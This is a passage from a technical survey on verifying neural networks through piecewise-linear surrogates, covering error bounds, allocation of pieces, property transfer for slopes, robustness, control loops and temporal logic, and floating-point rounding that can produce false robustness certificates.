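If the surrogate satisfies the specification for every input in the region and every choice of neuron errors between −e and e, then so does f. For any such input, let z be a neuron's pre-activation in f, and set that neuron's error to s = ψ(z) − ψ̂(z). This error lies between −e and e, and adding it to ψ̂(z) gives exactly ψ(z). With the errors set this way at every neuron, the surrogate reproduces every value in f, layer by layer, including the output.

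The pre-activation ranges only have to contain the values that occur in f, because the proof uses ψ and ψ̂ only at those values, whereas a gap bound needs ranges that cover both networks.

### How much tighter the result is

The two-layer tanh network shows the difference. With chords 0.25 apart, e is 0.0061 and the largest output of g is 0.3734. Near that input, an error of 0.0061 at either k₁ or k₂ raises the output by 0.0061, so errors at both add 0.0122. Raising h₁ and h₂ together by 0.0061 leaves the pre-activation of k₂ unchanged, because they enter it with opposite signs, but raises the pre-activation of k₁ by half as much, which adds 0.003 to the output. The worst total is therefore 0.3734 + 0.0122 + 0.003, or about 0.389.

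| Method | Lowest limit it can prove for f |
|---|---|
| Margin from the recurrence | 0.407 |
| Margin from the difference zonotope | 0.397 |
| Error variables between −e and e | 0.389 |
| Error variables with separate bounds for each piece | 0.383 |
| True maximum of f | 0.377 |

With error variables, the solver can prove the limit of 0.40, which the recurrence left undecided, without any extra pieces. This works because the solver uses the slopes at the input it is considering and keeps the signs of the weights. If the surrogate consists of chords and the solver is exact, error variables never give a weaker result than a margin from the recurrence, because the recurrence also bounds how far they can move the output. They can, however, give a weaker result than a margin from an exact comparison of the two networks. If the true gap is close to the 0.0069 found at one input, that margin would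 be small enough to prove limits down to about 0.381.

The remaining slack comes from letting s take any value at any input. A chord's actual error depends on z. It is zero at the breakpoints and, for tanh, never negative to the right of zero. An exact encoding already records which piece each neuron is on, so the engineer can bound s separately on each piece, for example between 0 and 0.0036 on the piece from 0 to 0.25. This gives the 0.383 in the table without new binary variables.

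### What it costs

In a mixed-integer linear program, each neuron gets one more continuous variable, s, and two more inequalities. Schwartz and colleagues note that solvers like Marabou can also treat s as a bounded real variable, whereas tools that propagate bounds, such as CROWN and DeepPoly, need code changes. For a verifier that accepts only ReLU networks, the engineer can make every s an extra network input and carry it forward to its layer. A ReLU neuron passes it on unchanged as ReLU(s + e) − e. This works poorly with tools that split the input region, because a network with five inputs and 300 neurons would then have 305 inputs.

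A larger drawback is that counterexamples may be false alarms. Suppose the limit is 0.38. With s between −e and e everywhere, the solver can return x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.665 with all four errors at +0.0061. But f outputs only 0.3738 there. The real error at k₁ is about −0.0016, so the solver's value has the wrong sign. The engineer has to run f on every counterexample, and if f meets the limit, the property is still neither proved nor refuted. A margin can confirm some counterexamples without running f, since f must break its limit wherever g exceeds c + ε.

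After a false alarm, the engineer can compare each s with the real error at that input and add pieces to the surrogate where the difference affects the output most. As with a margin, adding pieces eventually settles any case in which f isn't exactly at the limit. The worst-case guarantee is no better than for a margin from the recurrence, because the surrogate and its error variables can each contribute an error of ε.

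### Earlier versions of the idea

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella enclosed the sigmoid in boxes, each covering an input interval of width p. Since the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, the curve rises by at most p/4 across an interval, so they let the output be anything from the value at the left end to p/4 above it. After each false alarm, they divided p by a fixed factor and tried again.

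Their test network predicted the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from six joint angles. The tool proved in one round that the prediction stays within ±0.6 metres, but needed 11 rounds to prove ±0.575. For ±0.55, it found a real violation after 12 rounds. No run took more than seven seconds, but the network had only three hidden neurons, as the blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016) points out. Pulina and Tacchella also found that adding the false alarms to the training data produced safer networks.

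Boxes are a crude enclosure. With p = 0.25, each box is 0.0625 high, about 80 times the largest error of a sigmoid chord of the same width.

Sherlock, a tool by Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, made the search on the piecewise-linear side faster. To find the largest output of a ReLU network, it alternates between two kinds of search:

1. Starting from some input, it climbs to higher outputs. Each step solves a linear program over the inputs that leave every neuron in the same phase.
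2. When the climb stalls at an output u, a mixed-integer program checks whether any input reaches u + δ, where δ is a chosen tolerance. If one does, the climb resumes from there. If none does, u + δ is a proved upper bound, at most δ above the true maximum.

The 2017 version handled only ReLU. According to Schwartz and colleagues, a later version replaced each smooth activation in advance with a piecewise-linear function of a chosen accuracy and accounted for the approximation error. They say this works for sigmoid and tanh, which can be approximated well with up to five pieces, but fails for learned activations with many bends. (Five pieces still leave an error of about 0.05 for tanh, so a tight error limit requires more pieces.) *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) argues that tools that enclose the sigmoid only once cannot make further progress if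 the proof fails, and proposes refining the enclosure instead.

### Sharing a budget of pieces

Pulina and Tacchella used the same p for every neuron. But some neurons' errors reach the output almost undiminished and others hardly at all, so a fixed number of pieces reduces the output error more if the sensitive neurons get more of them. Ladner and Althoff use sensitivity analysis to choose where to reduce the error, and repeat this until the proof succeeds or they reach a set number of rounds. Schwartz and colleagues allocate all the pieces in advance.

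Their method starts with a table for each neuron that lists the smallest error e(k) achievable with k pieces, which comes from Bellman's dynamic program. It also uses the weights S from the recurrence, which limit how much of each neuron's error can reach the output. Given a total budget of B pieces, the method picks one k per neuron to minimise

Σ S · e(k), subject to Σ k ≤ B.

This is a multiple-choice knapsack problem in which each neuron has several items, the engineer must take exactly one of them, and an item's weight is its number of pieces. The general problem is NP-hard, but the weights here are small whole numbers, so a second dynamic program solves it in time proportional to B times the number of neurons times the largest k. The experiments used an integer-programming solver for this step.

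For example, take two tanh neurons with pre-activations between 0 and 2 and breakpoints at multiples of 0.5. The smallest errors for one to four chords are 0.2825, 0.0818, 0.0430 and 0.0233. Suppose S is 4 for one neuron and 1 for the other, and the budget is six chords in total. Using three chords for each neuron gives a bound of 4 · 0.0430 + 0.0430 = 0.215. Using four for the more sensitive neuron and two for the other lowers the bound to 4 · 0.0233 + 0.0818 = 0.175.

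With many pieces, e(k) shrinks roughly as 1/k². For neurons with the same activation and range, the best k then grows as the cube root of S, so a neuron with eight times the sensitivity should get twice as many pieces. Let e be the error when all neurons get equal shares. In the two-layer tanh network, where S runs only from 1 to 2, sharing the pieces by sensitivity would reduce the recurrence's bound from 5.5e to about 5.3e. In the random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons, S grows about eightfold with each layer further from the output, and the bound would fall from 4,680e to about 1,690e, which is still too large to be useful.

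### What the experiments found

Schwartz and colleagues tested the method on Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn a separate function of one variable for each connection instead of using one fixed activation function throughout. The networks they report on have 20 to about 22,000 parameters. They compared giving every function the same number of pieces with choosing the numbers by solving the knapsack problem. Both approaches used error variables, Bellman's algorithm and the same total number of pieces. They then measured the width of the proved output range for inputs within a radius r of zero, where narrower is better. These are the results for six of the 13 networks, with an average of five pieces per function.

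| Network | Parameters | r = 0.01, equal | r = 0.01, knapsack | r = 0.1, equal | r = 0.1, knapsack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bessel function | 20 | 1.046 | 1.046 | 1.327 | 1.327 |
| Product of two inputs | 60 | 0.936 | 0.964 | 1.011 | 1.031 |
| Spherical harmonic | 140 | 3.722 | 2.573 | 3.946 | 2.691 |
| Exponential with 100 inputs | 1,010 | 0.259 | 0.235 | 0.282 | 0.254 |
| Knee angle from a prosthesis | 3,616 | 0.748 | 0.792 | 0.989 | 1.018 |
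| Weather forecast | 22,272 | 0.715 | 0.511 | 0.877 | 0.691 |

At both radii, the knapsack gave a narrower range on ten networks, a wider one on two, and the same on the Bessel network, which has only one function and so nothing to share. The abstract's description of the ranges as "consistently" narrower is therefore slightly overstated. The knapsack can give a wider range because it minimises the recurrence's worst-case bound, and the allocation that does this need not be best for the tighter bound the solver computes.

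The widths also change little with the size of the input region. Going from r = 0.01 to r = 0.1 makes each input's interval ten times as wide, but the knapsack range for the weather network grows only from 0.511 to 0.691. A straight line through those two values gives about 0.49 at r = 0, where the input is a single point and the true width is zero. The error is clearer in the Bessel network, which was trained to approximate J₀(20x). That function varies by only 0.01 for x between −0.01 and 0.01, yet the proved range is 1.046 wide. Unless the network fits the function very badly, almost all of that width is surrogate error.

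This is probably because the method builds its pieces once, for a large input domain, and reuses them for every query. Five pieces have to cover all the bends of each curve, even when a query reaches only a short part of it. Rebuilding the surrogate for a small region would reduce e, but the engineer would have to do it again for each region. The results show that the knapsack usually distributes errors better, but not that five pieces are enough to verify anything useful. Without the grid correction, these widths are only estimates.

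The solver could handle the weather network, which has 2,784 learned functions and about 13,900 pieces in total. On a power-grid network with 6,656 functions and 53,248 parameters, it timed out at 1,000 seconds per problem for all but the smallest budgets, in both arms. Solving times were otherwise similar in the two arms, and choosing the pieces took negligible time on the three largest networks that finished. None of the tests used tanh, sigmoid or GELU. Neurons that share one activation function differ only in their ranges and sensitivities, so the knapsack may help them less.

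### Enclosing the activation between two staircases

The step-envelope model of Li and colleagues uses flat steps instead of sloping pieces. For an activation that never decreases, the lower staircase takes the curve's value at the left end of each step, and the upper staircase takes the value at the right end. Each neuron then has a lower and an upper value at a given input. Interval arithmetic combines one layer's values into a lower and an upper pre-activation for each neuron in the next layer. The lower staircase maps the lower pre-activation to that neuron's lower value, and the upper staircase maps the upper pre-activation to its upper value.

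The solver searches over inputs for the worst output value. Because the two values propagate separately, an error at h₁ can't cancel between k₁ and k₂, as it can with a single error variable.

Steps can be up to twice as wide as the |m|/(2C) that Li and colleagues give as sufficient for a verdict, where m is the correct label's true lead over a rival at the worst input and C is the constant from their error bound. Their theorem puts the computed lower and upper bounds on m within CΔ of it for steps of width Δ. If m is positive and Δ is below m/C, the lower bound is therefore at least m − CΔ, which is above zero. The same argument works for the upper bound when m is negative.

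In the two-layer tanh network, the computed maximum can exceed the true one by up to 6Δ. The proof of the 0.40 limit is guaranteed to succeed once Δ is at most 0.0038, which takes about 1,050 flat steps between −2 and 2. The proof with error variables used 16 chords. Flat steps suited Li and colleagues because their special-purpose hardware works only with binary variables, and sloping pieces would also require encoding continuous values in binary. With a logarithmic encoding, 1,050 steps take 11 binary variables per staircase.

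The paper tests the model on a sigmoid network that classifies handwritten digits, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. For 100 images, it varies the allowed change per pixel from 0.02 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of images on which the network is robust falls from 94 to 1 percent as the allowed change grows, so the test includes many close cases. As the number of steps per neuron rises from 2 to 64, the share of conclusive verdicts approaches 100 percent for every allowed change. The paper lists 288 binary variables for 64 steps, enough for 48 staircases. The network has 96 hidden neurons with two staircases each, so the listed count probably covers only part of the network.

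Splitting the problem between the hardware and a conventional solver can miss a few proofs that a direct solver finds. On a small two-dimensional data set, the split version certified 30 samples for a sigmoid network at one perturbation size, while a direct solver certified 31.

Staircases are also sound for activations that jump, such as a circuit that switches from a polynomial to a constant. But if a pre-activation can fall at the jump, finer steps no longer guarantee a verdict, because the two staircases always differ there by at least the height of the jump.

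### Choosing between a margin and error variables

A margin is a sensible first choice because any exact verifier can check the tightened specification without modification, and each counterexample is an input where g actually violates the tightened limit.

A margin is also convenient when there are many specifications. A gap bound ε holds for every output condition and every region inside the one it covers, so an engineer with 200 limits to check computes ε once and then runs the verifier 200 times on plain g. With error variables, the engineer can reuse the surrogate and its values of e, but the verifier must recompute their combined effect in every run.

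Error variables work better when the tightened check fails although f seems to satisfy the specification, or when ε is so large that the tightened limit is impossible to meet. They require a solver that accepts free variables and a network small enough for an exact search. If the counterexample is a false alarm, separate error bounds for each piece are worth trying before adding more pieces, because they add no binary variables.

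## Properties that close outputs do not carry over

The transfer lemma covers conditions on the outputs at a single input. Engineers may also want a price estimate that never falls when quality rises, a classifier that treats similar people alike, or a vehicle that stays in its lane for an hour. A bound on |f − g| is not enough to transfer these properties from g to f.

### Slopes

Two curves can be close everywhere and still have different slopes. A chord's slope is the average slope of the curve over the same interval, so it differs from the curve's slope at any point in that interval by at most h · max|ψ″| / 2, where h is the chord's width. For tanh with h = 0.25, this bound is 0.096, and the actual difference comes close to it at z = 0.75. The values differ by at most 0.0061. Halving h divides the error in value by four but the error in slope only by two.

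Suppose that F(x) = tanh(x) − 0.79x must never decrease for x between 0 and 0.5. A piecewise-linear surrogate with breakpoints at 0, 0.25 and 0.5 has slopes of 0.980 − 0.79 = 0.190 and 0.869 − 0.79 = 0.079. Both are positive, so a verifier correctly proves that the surrogate rises over the whole interval. But the slope of tanh at 0.5 is 0.786, which is less than 0.79, and F falls from about x = 0.495 onwards. The total fall is only about 0.00001, far less than the gap in value between F and its surrogate.

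The remedy is to require a margin on the surrogate's slope. The slope error on the second piece is at most 0.091, so the surrogate's slope there should be at least 0.091, and a slope of 0.079 is too small. For tanh(x) − 0.7x, the surrogate's slope on that piece is 0.169, which meets the requirement, and the function does increase throughout the piece.

In a deeper network, the slope errors build up through the chain rule. Let q be the rate at which a neuron's pre-activation changes with one of the network's inputs in f, and q̂ the rate in g. The rates at the neuron's output then differ by

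|ψ′(z)q − ψ̂′(ẑ)q̂| ≤ Λ|q − q̂| + s|q̂|,

where s is the slope error plus max|ψ″| · |z − ẑ|. The extra term is there because the two networks evaluate their slopes at slightly different points.

For the two-layer tanh network, this recurrence bounds the slope gap by 0.47 for x₁ and 0.70 for x₂, while the output gap is 0.034. At the origin, the slope of f with respect to x₁ is only 0.25, so the surrogate doesn't determine even its sign. Reducing the slope gap for x₁ to 0.01 would take about 45 times as many pieces, whereas reducing the output gap to 0.01 would take fewer than twice as many.

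Bounding the slopes of f directly is therefore usually better. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that a differentiable function never decreases in an input exactly when its partial derivative with respect to that input is never negative. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each active neuron adds a fixed amount to the slope, so a mixed-integer program can find the lowest slope. For deeper networks, the method checks blocks of two layers separately, which can reject a network that is monotonic as a whole.

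Liu and colleagues also penalise negative slopes during training. With a penalty that starts at zero, the lowest slope always ended up slightly negative, so they added a small constant b to create some slack. (Their printed penalty, max(b, −slope)², has no effect on slopes between −b and 0. Using max(0, b − slope)² would give the slack they want.)

Newer tools bound the slopes of smooth networks too:

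- *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to extend a network's computation graph with nodes that calculate its gradient. The verifier then bounds those nodes in the same way as ordinary outputs.
- *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) encloses the derivative of each activation function, and the products between layers, in linear bounds. Barrier functions certify that a system stays in a safe set, and the conditions on them involve gradients as well as values.
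- *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) bounds how much a network's derivatives can change within a given distance of a point, in order to check networks that solve differential equations.
- *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) bounds the Lipschitz constant of a partial derivative. For F, the slope at 0 is 0.21 and changes by at most 0.77 per unit of x, so one evaluation proves that F rises up to x = 0.27.

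### Equalities and ties

A margin doesn't help with a condition that f meets with no slack. If the specification requires f(0) = 0, the tightened set is empty for every positive ε, because no value stays zero under every error of size up to ε. The same applies if the outputs for x and −x must be exact opposites.

Some equalities follow from the network's formula, as both of these do for a tanh network without biases. Otherwise the engineer has to replace the equality with a tolerance, such as |f(0)| ≤ 0.01, which can transfer once ε is below 0.01.

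Monotonicity has no slack either when an engineer tests it by comparing outputs, since the outputs for x and for a slightly larger x′ can be almost equal. If g never decreases, then

f(x′) ≥ g(x′) − ε ≥ g(x) − ε ≥ f(x) − 2ε,

so raising the input never lowers f by more than 2ε. For some uses that is enough.

### Comparing two runs

The gap also counts twice in global robustness, which Fukuda and colleagues define as a condition on every pair of inputs in a region. If the inputs differ by at most r, the outputs may differ by at most δ. For such a pair,

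|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ |f(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − g(x′)| + |g(x′) − f(x′)|,

so the engineer has to prove the property on g with δ − 2ε in place of δ.

In the two-layer tanh network, 2ε is 0.068. For r = 0.01, multiplying the absolute weights through the layers shows that the output of f changes by at most 6.25r = 0.0625. A limit of δ = 0.065 therefore holds and is easy to prove from the weights, but a proof on the surrogate fails because the tightened limit, δ − 2ε = −0.003, is negative.

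The slope gap gives a smaller margin when the inputs are close, because the errors at x and x′ are then nearly equal and mostly cancel. Moving each input by at most 0.01 changes f − g by at most 0.47 · 0.01 + 0.70 · 0.01, or about 0.012. This margin shrinks as r shrinks, while 2ε stays the same.

A continuous classifier that uses two labels in a connected region has a boundary where the labels tie, and inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close. A rule that similar inputs always get the same label is therefore false for any useful classifier. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, require agreement only when the network's confidence in one of the two labels exceeds a threshold κ. They apply the same condition to fairness, comparing people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender.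 The later tool TwoSafe also supports a weaker version, which requires agreement only when confidence in both labels exceeds κ.

Confidence comes from softmax, which their verifier can't represent. They replace it with a piecewise-linear surrogate built from maxima and a 35-segment sigmoid with an error of at most 0.005. To cover the real network at threshold κ, they prove the property on the surrogate at the lower threshold κ − b, where, for n labels,

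b = (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 0.01.

The theorem also requires the surrogate's confidence to exceed 1/2. It is of little use with ten labels, where b is 0.51, compared with only 0.01 for two labels.

Even the smaller shift can matter. On a network trained on COMPAS, a data set for predicting reoffending, they found pairs of people who differed in ethnicity and got different labels at a confidence threshold of 0.99, but they report a proof of fairness above 0.999. If the surrogate query used 0.999 as its threshold, the theorem covers the real network only above 1.009, and confidence cannot exceed 1. Their robustness proof for a credit-risk network holds at thresholds above 0.75, which leaves plenty of room for the shift.

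### How the gap builds up in a feedback loop

A controller's output affects the next state, which is its next input. Small differences between f and g can therefore accumulate even if both controllers start in the same state.

Let P(x, u) be the next state when the controller outputs u in state x. After some number of steps, let the state be x under f and x̂ under g, with a distance d between them. One step later, the distance is at most

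|P(x, f(x)) − P(x, g(x))| + |P(x, g(x)) − P(x̂, g(x̂))|.

The first term is the effect of the output gap. It is at most ε if changing the control by some amount never moves the next state by more than that amount. (If it can move the state by up to Lᵤ times as much, replace ε by Lᵤε below.) The second term compares two states under the same controller, g. It is at most Ld if this closed loop stretches differences by at most L per step. Starting from a distance of zero, the bound after n steps is

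dₙ = ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1),

or nε if L is exactly 1.

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5ε | 9.9ε | 10.0ε |
| 1 | 10ε | 50ε | 100ε |
| 1.05 | 12.6ε | 209ε | 2,610ε |
| 1.1 | 15.9ε | 1,164ε | 137,796ε |

At L = 0.9, the distance stays below 10ε at every step. At L = 1.05, keeping it below 0.034 for 50 steps requires an output gap of 0.00016, which takes roughly 15 times as many pieces as a gap of 0.034. The bound on the gap must also hold at the states f visits, so the region where it holds must extend at least dₙ beyond the states g can reach.

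### Treating the gap as a disturbance

Safety can carry over from g to f even if the two trajectories drift apart. In every state x, f outputs g(x) + w for some w of size at most ε. A trajectory under f is therefore a trajectory under g with a disturbance added to each output. If the safety proof for g holds for every sequence of disturbances of size at most ε, it covers f for any number of steps.

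Suppose the next state is 1.05x + u and the surrogate controller is g(x) = −0.15x. With a disturbance w of magnitude at most ε, the next state is 0.9x + w. If x is between −1 and 1, the next state has magnitude at most 0.9 + ε. This single-step check proves that the system stays in that interval forever as long as ε is at most 0.1. The state may not converge to zero, however, because convergence to a point is another condition without slack. The argument guarantees only that the state ends up within about 10ε of zero.

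In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to model predictive control (MPC). An MPC plans many steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem, carries out the first step and then plans again. For a simulated chemical reactor, solving the problem took 0.71 seconds on average, while a tanh network trained to imitate the controller took 3 milliseconds. They designed the MPC to tolerate any control error up to η = 0.0051, where the control can vary by 2. Any network whose output stays within η of the MPC's therefore satisfies the constraints and brings the state into a small set around the target.

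The planner has to obey tighter limits on later steps to leave room for the errors. Hertneck and colleagues used the fact that a suitable feedback can shrink differences between trajectories, by a factor of about 0.996 per step in their measure. The tightening then grows like the sum above with L below 1, and reaches about 27 percent after the plan's 180 steps. They calculate that an earlier method based on Lipschitz constants would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which a trained network cannot realistically achieve. An error that grows by a factor of 1.7 per step grows by a factor of more than 10⁴¹ over 180 steps, which is enough to produce a limit that small.

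In a statistical test of the error bound η, the network stayed within the bound throughout 99.87 percent of 34,980 trajectories from random starting states. This gives 99 percent confidence that the guarantees hold for at least 99 percent of starting states, but it doesn't prove that they hold for all.

Later work replaced the statistical test with conditions on the training data. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) designs the training to meet a chosen error bound, and Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, extend the approach to controllers whose output can jump between regions. If the network's error is at most ε₀ at every training point, and every state lies within δ of a suitable training point, the error anywhere is at most

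ε₀ + (L_MPC + L_NN)δ,

where the two constants limit how fast the MPC and the network change. For a reactor with four state variables, an error bound of 0.05 required 6.4 million training points. The largest error in 16,000 test evaluations was 0.00086.

The guarantee holds only if its constants are valid. Alsmeier and colleagues enforced L_NN during training, but they estimated L_MPC from slopes at 10,000 sampled points, which could miss a steeper slope elsewhere. The guarantee also requires the training point and the state to lie in the same smooth region of the MPC's output, which dense sampling alone doesn't ensure.

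In the drone example from Alsmeier and colleagues, with a stretch of L = 1.05, a control error of up to 3 newtons and a 30-step plan, the tightening removes 31 percent of the allowed altitude range and 37 percent of the velocity range. By the same formula, a 50-step plan would leave no allowed velocities. They suggest that planning with a stabilising feedback could slow the tightening's growth with plan length.

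The disturbance method also reduces a question about behavior over time to a condition on individual states. The network's output must stay within η of the MPC's at each state, so the transfer lemma applies. If g stays within η − ε of the MPC, then f stays within η, and the guarantees hold for f.

### Specifications about timing

Some requirements describe a whole trajectory, such as "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 seconds". Engineers write them in a temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually within 2 seconds" to ordinary logic. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, give such formulas a number in place of true or false:

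- A basic condition, such as x < 4, gets the distance from x to the boundary of the allowed set, with a minus sign if x is outside.
- "And" takes the smaller of two numbers, "or" takes the larger, and "not" changes the sign.
- "Always" takes the smallest number over the relevant times, and "eventually" takes the largest.

If the result is positive, the trajectory satisfies the formula, and so does every trajectory whose distance from it is always less than the result.

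Suppose the surrogate controller produces the states 3, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and the specification requires the state to always stay below 4 and eventually drop below 0.5. The first requirement has a margin of min(1, 2.8, 3.6, 3.7) = 1 and the second has a margin of max(−2.5, −0.7, 0.1, 0.2) = 0.2, so the overall margin is the smaller of the two, 0.2. With L = 1.05 and ε = 0.034, the trajectories under f and g are at most 3.15ε = 0.107 apart after three steps. This is less than 0.2, so the trajectory under f also satisfies the specification. To cover every starting state, the engineer has to prove that the margin exceeds the distance bound for all trajectories under g, not only for simulated ones.

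Fainekos and Pappas's *MTL Robust Testing and Verification for LPV Systems* combines these numbers with approximate bisimulation, which bounds the distance between the trajectories of two systems.

If the result is zero, the engineer cannot transfer the property, because an arbitrarily small change might make the formula false. The number can also be too low. If x is constantly 0, the formula "always (x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0)" gets zero, although every trajectory satisfies it. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the number is exact for a satisfied formula built from basic conditions with only "and" and "always", so merging alternatives into a single allowed set before running the check can help. The method compares the two trajectories at the same times, so if the deployed program reacts late, the engineer has to bound the effect of the delay separately.

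## Rounding and the order of operations: from the real-valued network to the running one

The earlier error budget for the deployed program p included a small term for rounding in sums and products, in addition to the gap between f and g. That term must bound the rounding error for every input in the region and every order in which the program might add the same numbers, since the order can change from run to run.

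### How a sum can depend on its order

A floating-point format stores a fixed number of significant bits. Its unit roundoff u is the largest relative error that one operation can incur from rounding to the nearest number the format can represent, provided the result is neither too large nor too close to zero. The value of u is 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) for float32, 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) for float16 and 2⁻⁵³ for float64.

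These errors make a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. Just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, neighbouring float32 numbers are 2 apart, so 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two of them and rounds to 2²⁴. Computing (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ therefore gives 0, while computing (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

A GPU splits long sums among many threads, and the order in which it combines the parts can vary. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) note in *TAO* that the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, or even in repeated runs on one GPU. A specification holds for such a program only if every output the program might produce satisfies it.

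Rounding can also break properties that hold with no margin. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In float32, its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003.

### Sound for the real-valued network, unsound for the running one

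If a verifier uses interval arithmetic and rounds every lower end down and every upper end up, its interval always contains the exact value. When it evaluates the sum above in the order (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1, each step is exact and the interval is [1, 1]. A program that adds in the other order returns 0, which lies outside the interval. Running the verifier in float64 doesn't help, because it still returns [1, 1].

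In 2025, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity distinguished theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier bounds the exact output, even though its own calculations round. A practically sound verifier bounds every output of the deployed program, in whatever environment it runs. They proved that interval analysis and its variants can be theoretically sound without being practically sound, and argued that practical soundness takes much more computation. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on features of the environment, such as the precision or the order of summation. None of the verifiers they tested was practically sound.

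Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports that α,β-CROWN, Marabou, nnenum and several other leading tools assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. An engineer who proves a property of g with one of these tools has to allow for rounding in both the network and the tool.

### False certificates

Szász and colleagues built their networks to deceive. Murray asked whether rounding also matters for ordinary networks, using a simple kind of robustness proof. The proof uses a Lipschitz constant L for the predicted label's lead over a rival. If that lead exceeds Lr at an input x, the predicted label stays ahead of that rival within distance r of x. When this holds for every rival, the certifier certifies that the label is constant within that distance.

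Global Lipschitz constants usually overestimate how fast the lead can fall, and this overestimate might have been large enough to cover the rounding error. Murray tested this idea on a formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues. The certifier calculates in exact fractions, but it also treats the network's arithmetic as exact, when in fact that arithmetic rounds.

Murray first searched for any false certificate at all, meaning a certified input with a differently classified input inside the certified radius, and collected 30 for each of three float32 image classifiers. Their radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. For the same models in float16, the radii were between 0.0004 and 0.009.

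A second search used the radii at which people normally evaluate these models (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10) and considered only ordinary images with 8-bit pixels. It found no false certificates for the three naturally trained models. Murray then changed the biases so that very large numbers appear in the last hidden layer and cancel at the output. This hardly affects the network in exact arithmetic, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In float32, rounding errors from the large numbers make the outputs deviate about a million times more.

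| Altered model | False certificates found | Share of certified test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

The search can miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher. Testing for accuracy wouldn't reveal the change, because the altered MNIST model classified 98.33 percent of test images correctly and the original 98.40 percent. So ignoring rounding is usually harmless for naturally trained float32 networks at normal radii, but a verifier that assumes real arithmetic can't distinguish those networks from altered ones.

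### Why a larger Lipschitz constant doesn't help

Rounding makes the output jump, and the jump doesn't shrink as two inputs get closer. In exact arithmetic, (x + 1) − 1 equals x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A program that computes it in float32 returns 0 at x = 2⁻²⁴, because x + 1 rounds down to 1. At the next float32 number, which is only 2⁻⁴⁷ larger, it returns 2⁻²³. The output changes by 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as much as the input.

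There are only finitely many float32 numbers, so some constant covers all these jumps, but it would be far too large to certify anything. Murray instead keeps the Lipschitz constant of f and separately bounds the distance between p and f.

### Bounding the deviation over the whole region

The method starts with a standard result about sums of products. If a program multiplies n pairs of numbers and adds the products, the error is at most

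((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · (sum of the absolute values of the products),

apart from a tiny allowance for results very close to zero. For small nu, the first factor is about nu. The bound holds for every order of addition, so one calculation covers all of them. For the sum of 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ it allows an error of about 6, and the actual error is 0 or 1.

For each layer i, Murray computes two numbers. The first, Rᵢ, bounds the length of the vector of outputs in f, and the second, Dᵢ, bounds the distance between that vector and the one in p. With ReLU activations, and leaving out the tiny allowance, they are

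Rᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖ Rᵢ₋₁ + ‖bᵢ‖,
Dᵢ = (‖Wᵢ‖ + κ‖|Wᵢ|‖) Dᵢ₋₁ + κ‖|Wᵢ|‖ Rᵢ₋₁ + u‖bᵢ‖.

Here ‖·‖ is the spectral norm for matrices and the Euclidean norm for vectors, |Wᵢ| is the entrywise absolute value of the weight matrix, and κ is about (n + 1)u for a layer with n inputs. The recurrence starts with D₀ = 0 and R₀ = ‖x‖ + r, so it holds for every input within distance r of x. It has the same form as the recurrence for surrogate errors.

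These formulas assume that nothing overflows. At each layer, the method uses the bounds from earlier layers to check that no product or sum can exceed the largest finite number, and only then calculates the next D.

To certify x, the argument goes from p to f and back:

1. At any input x′ within distance r, the lead in p is at most E_ball lower than the lead in f.
2. The lead in f at x′ is at most Lr lower than its lead at x.
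3. At x, the lead in f is at most E_centre lower than the lead that p actually computed.

The label is therefore constant if the computed lead exceeds Lr + E_ball + E_centre. The two error terms come from D and R at the last hidden layer and from rounding in the output layer. The program rounds the two scores separately, so their errors in that layer might not cancel, and the bound has to add them.

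Power iteration, a common way to calculate spectral norms, approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small. Murray uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, and adds a bound on the calculation's float64 rounding error. On the CIFAR-10 model this took 19.5 seconds, compared with tens of hours using exact fractions.

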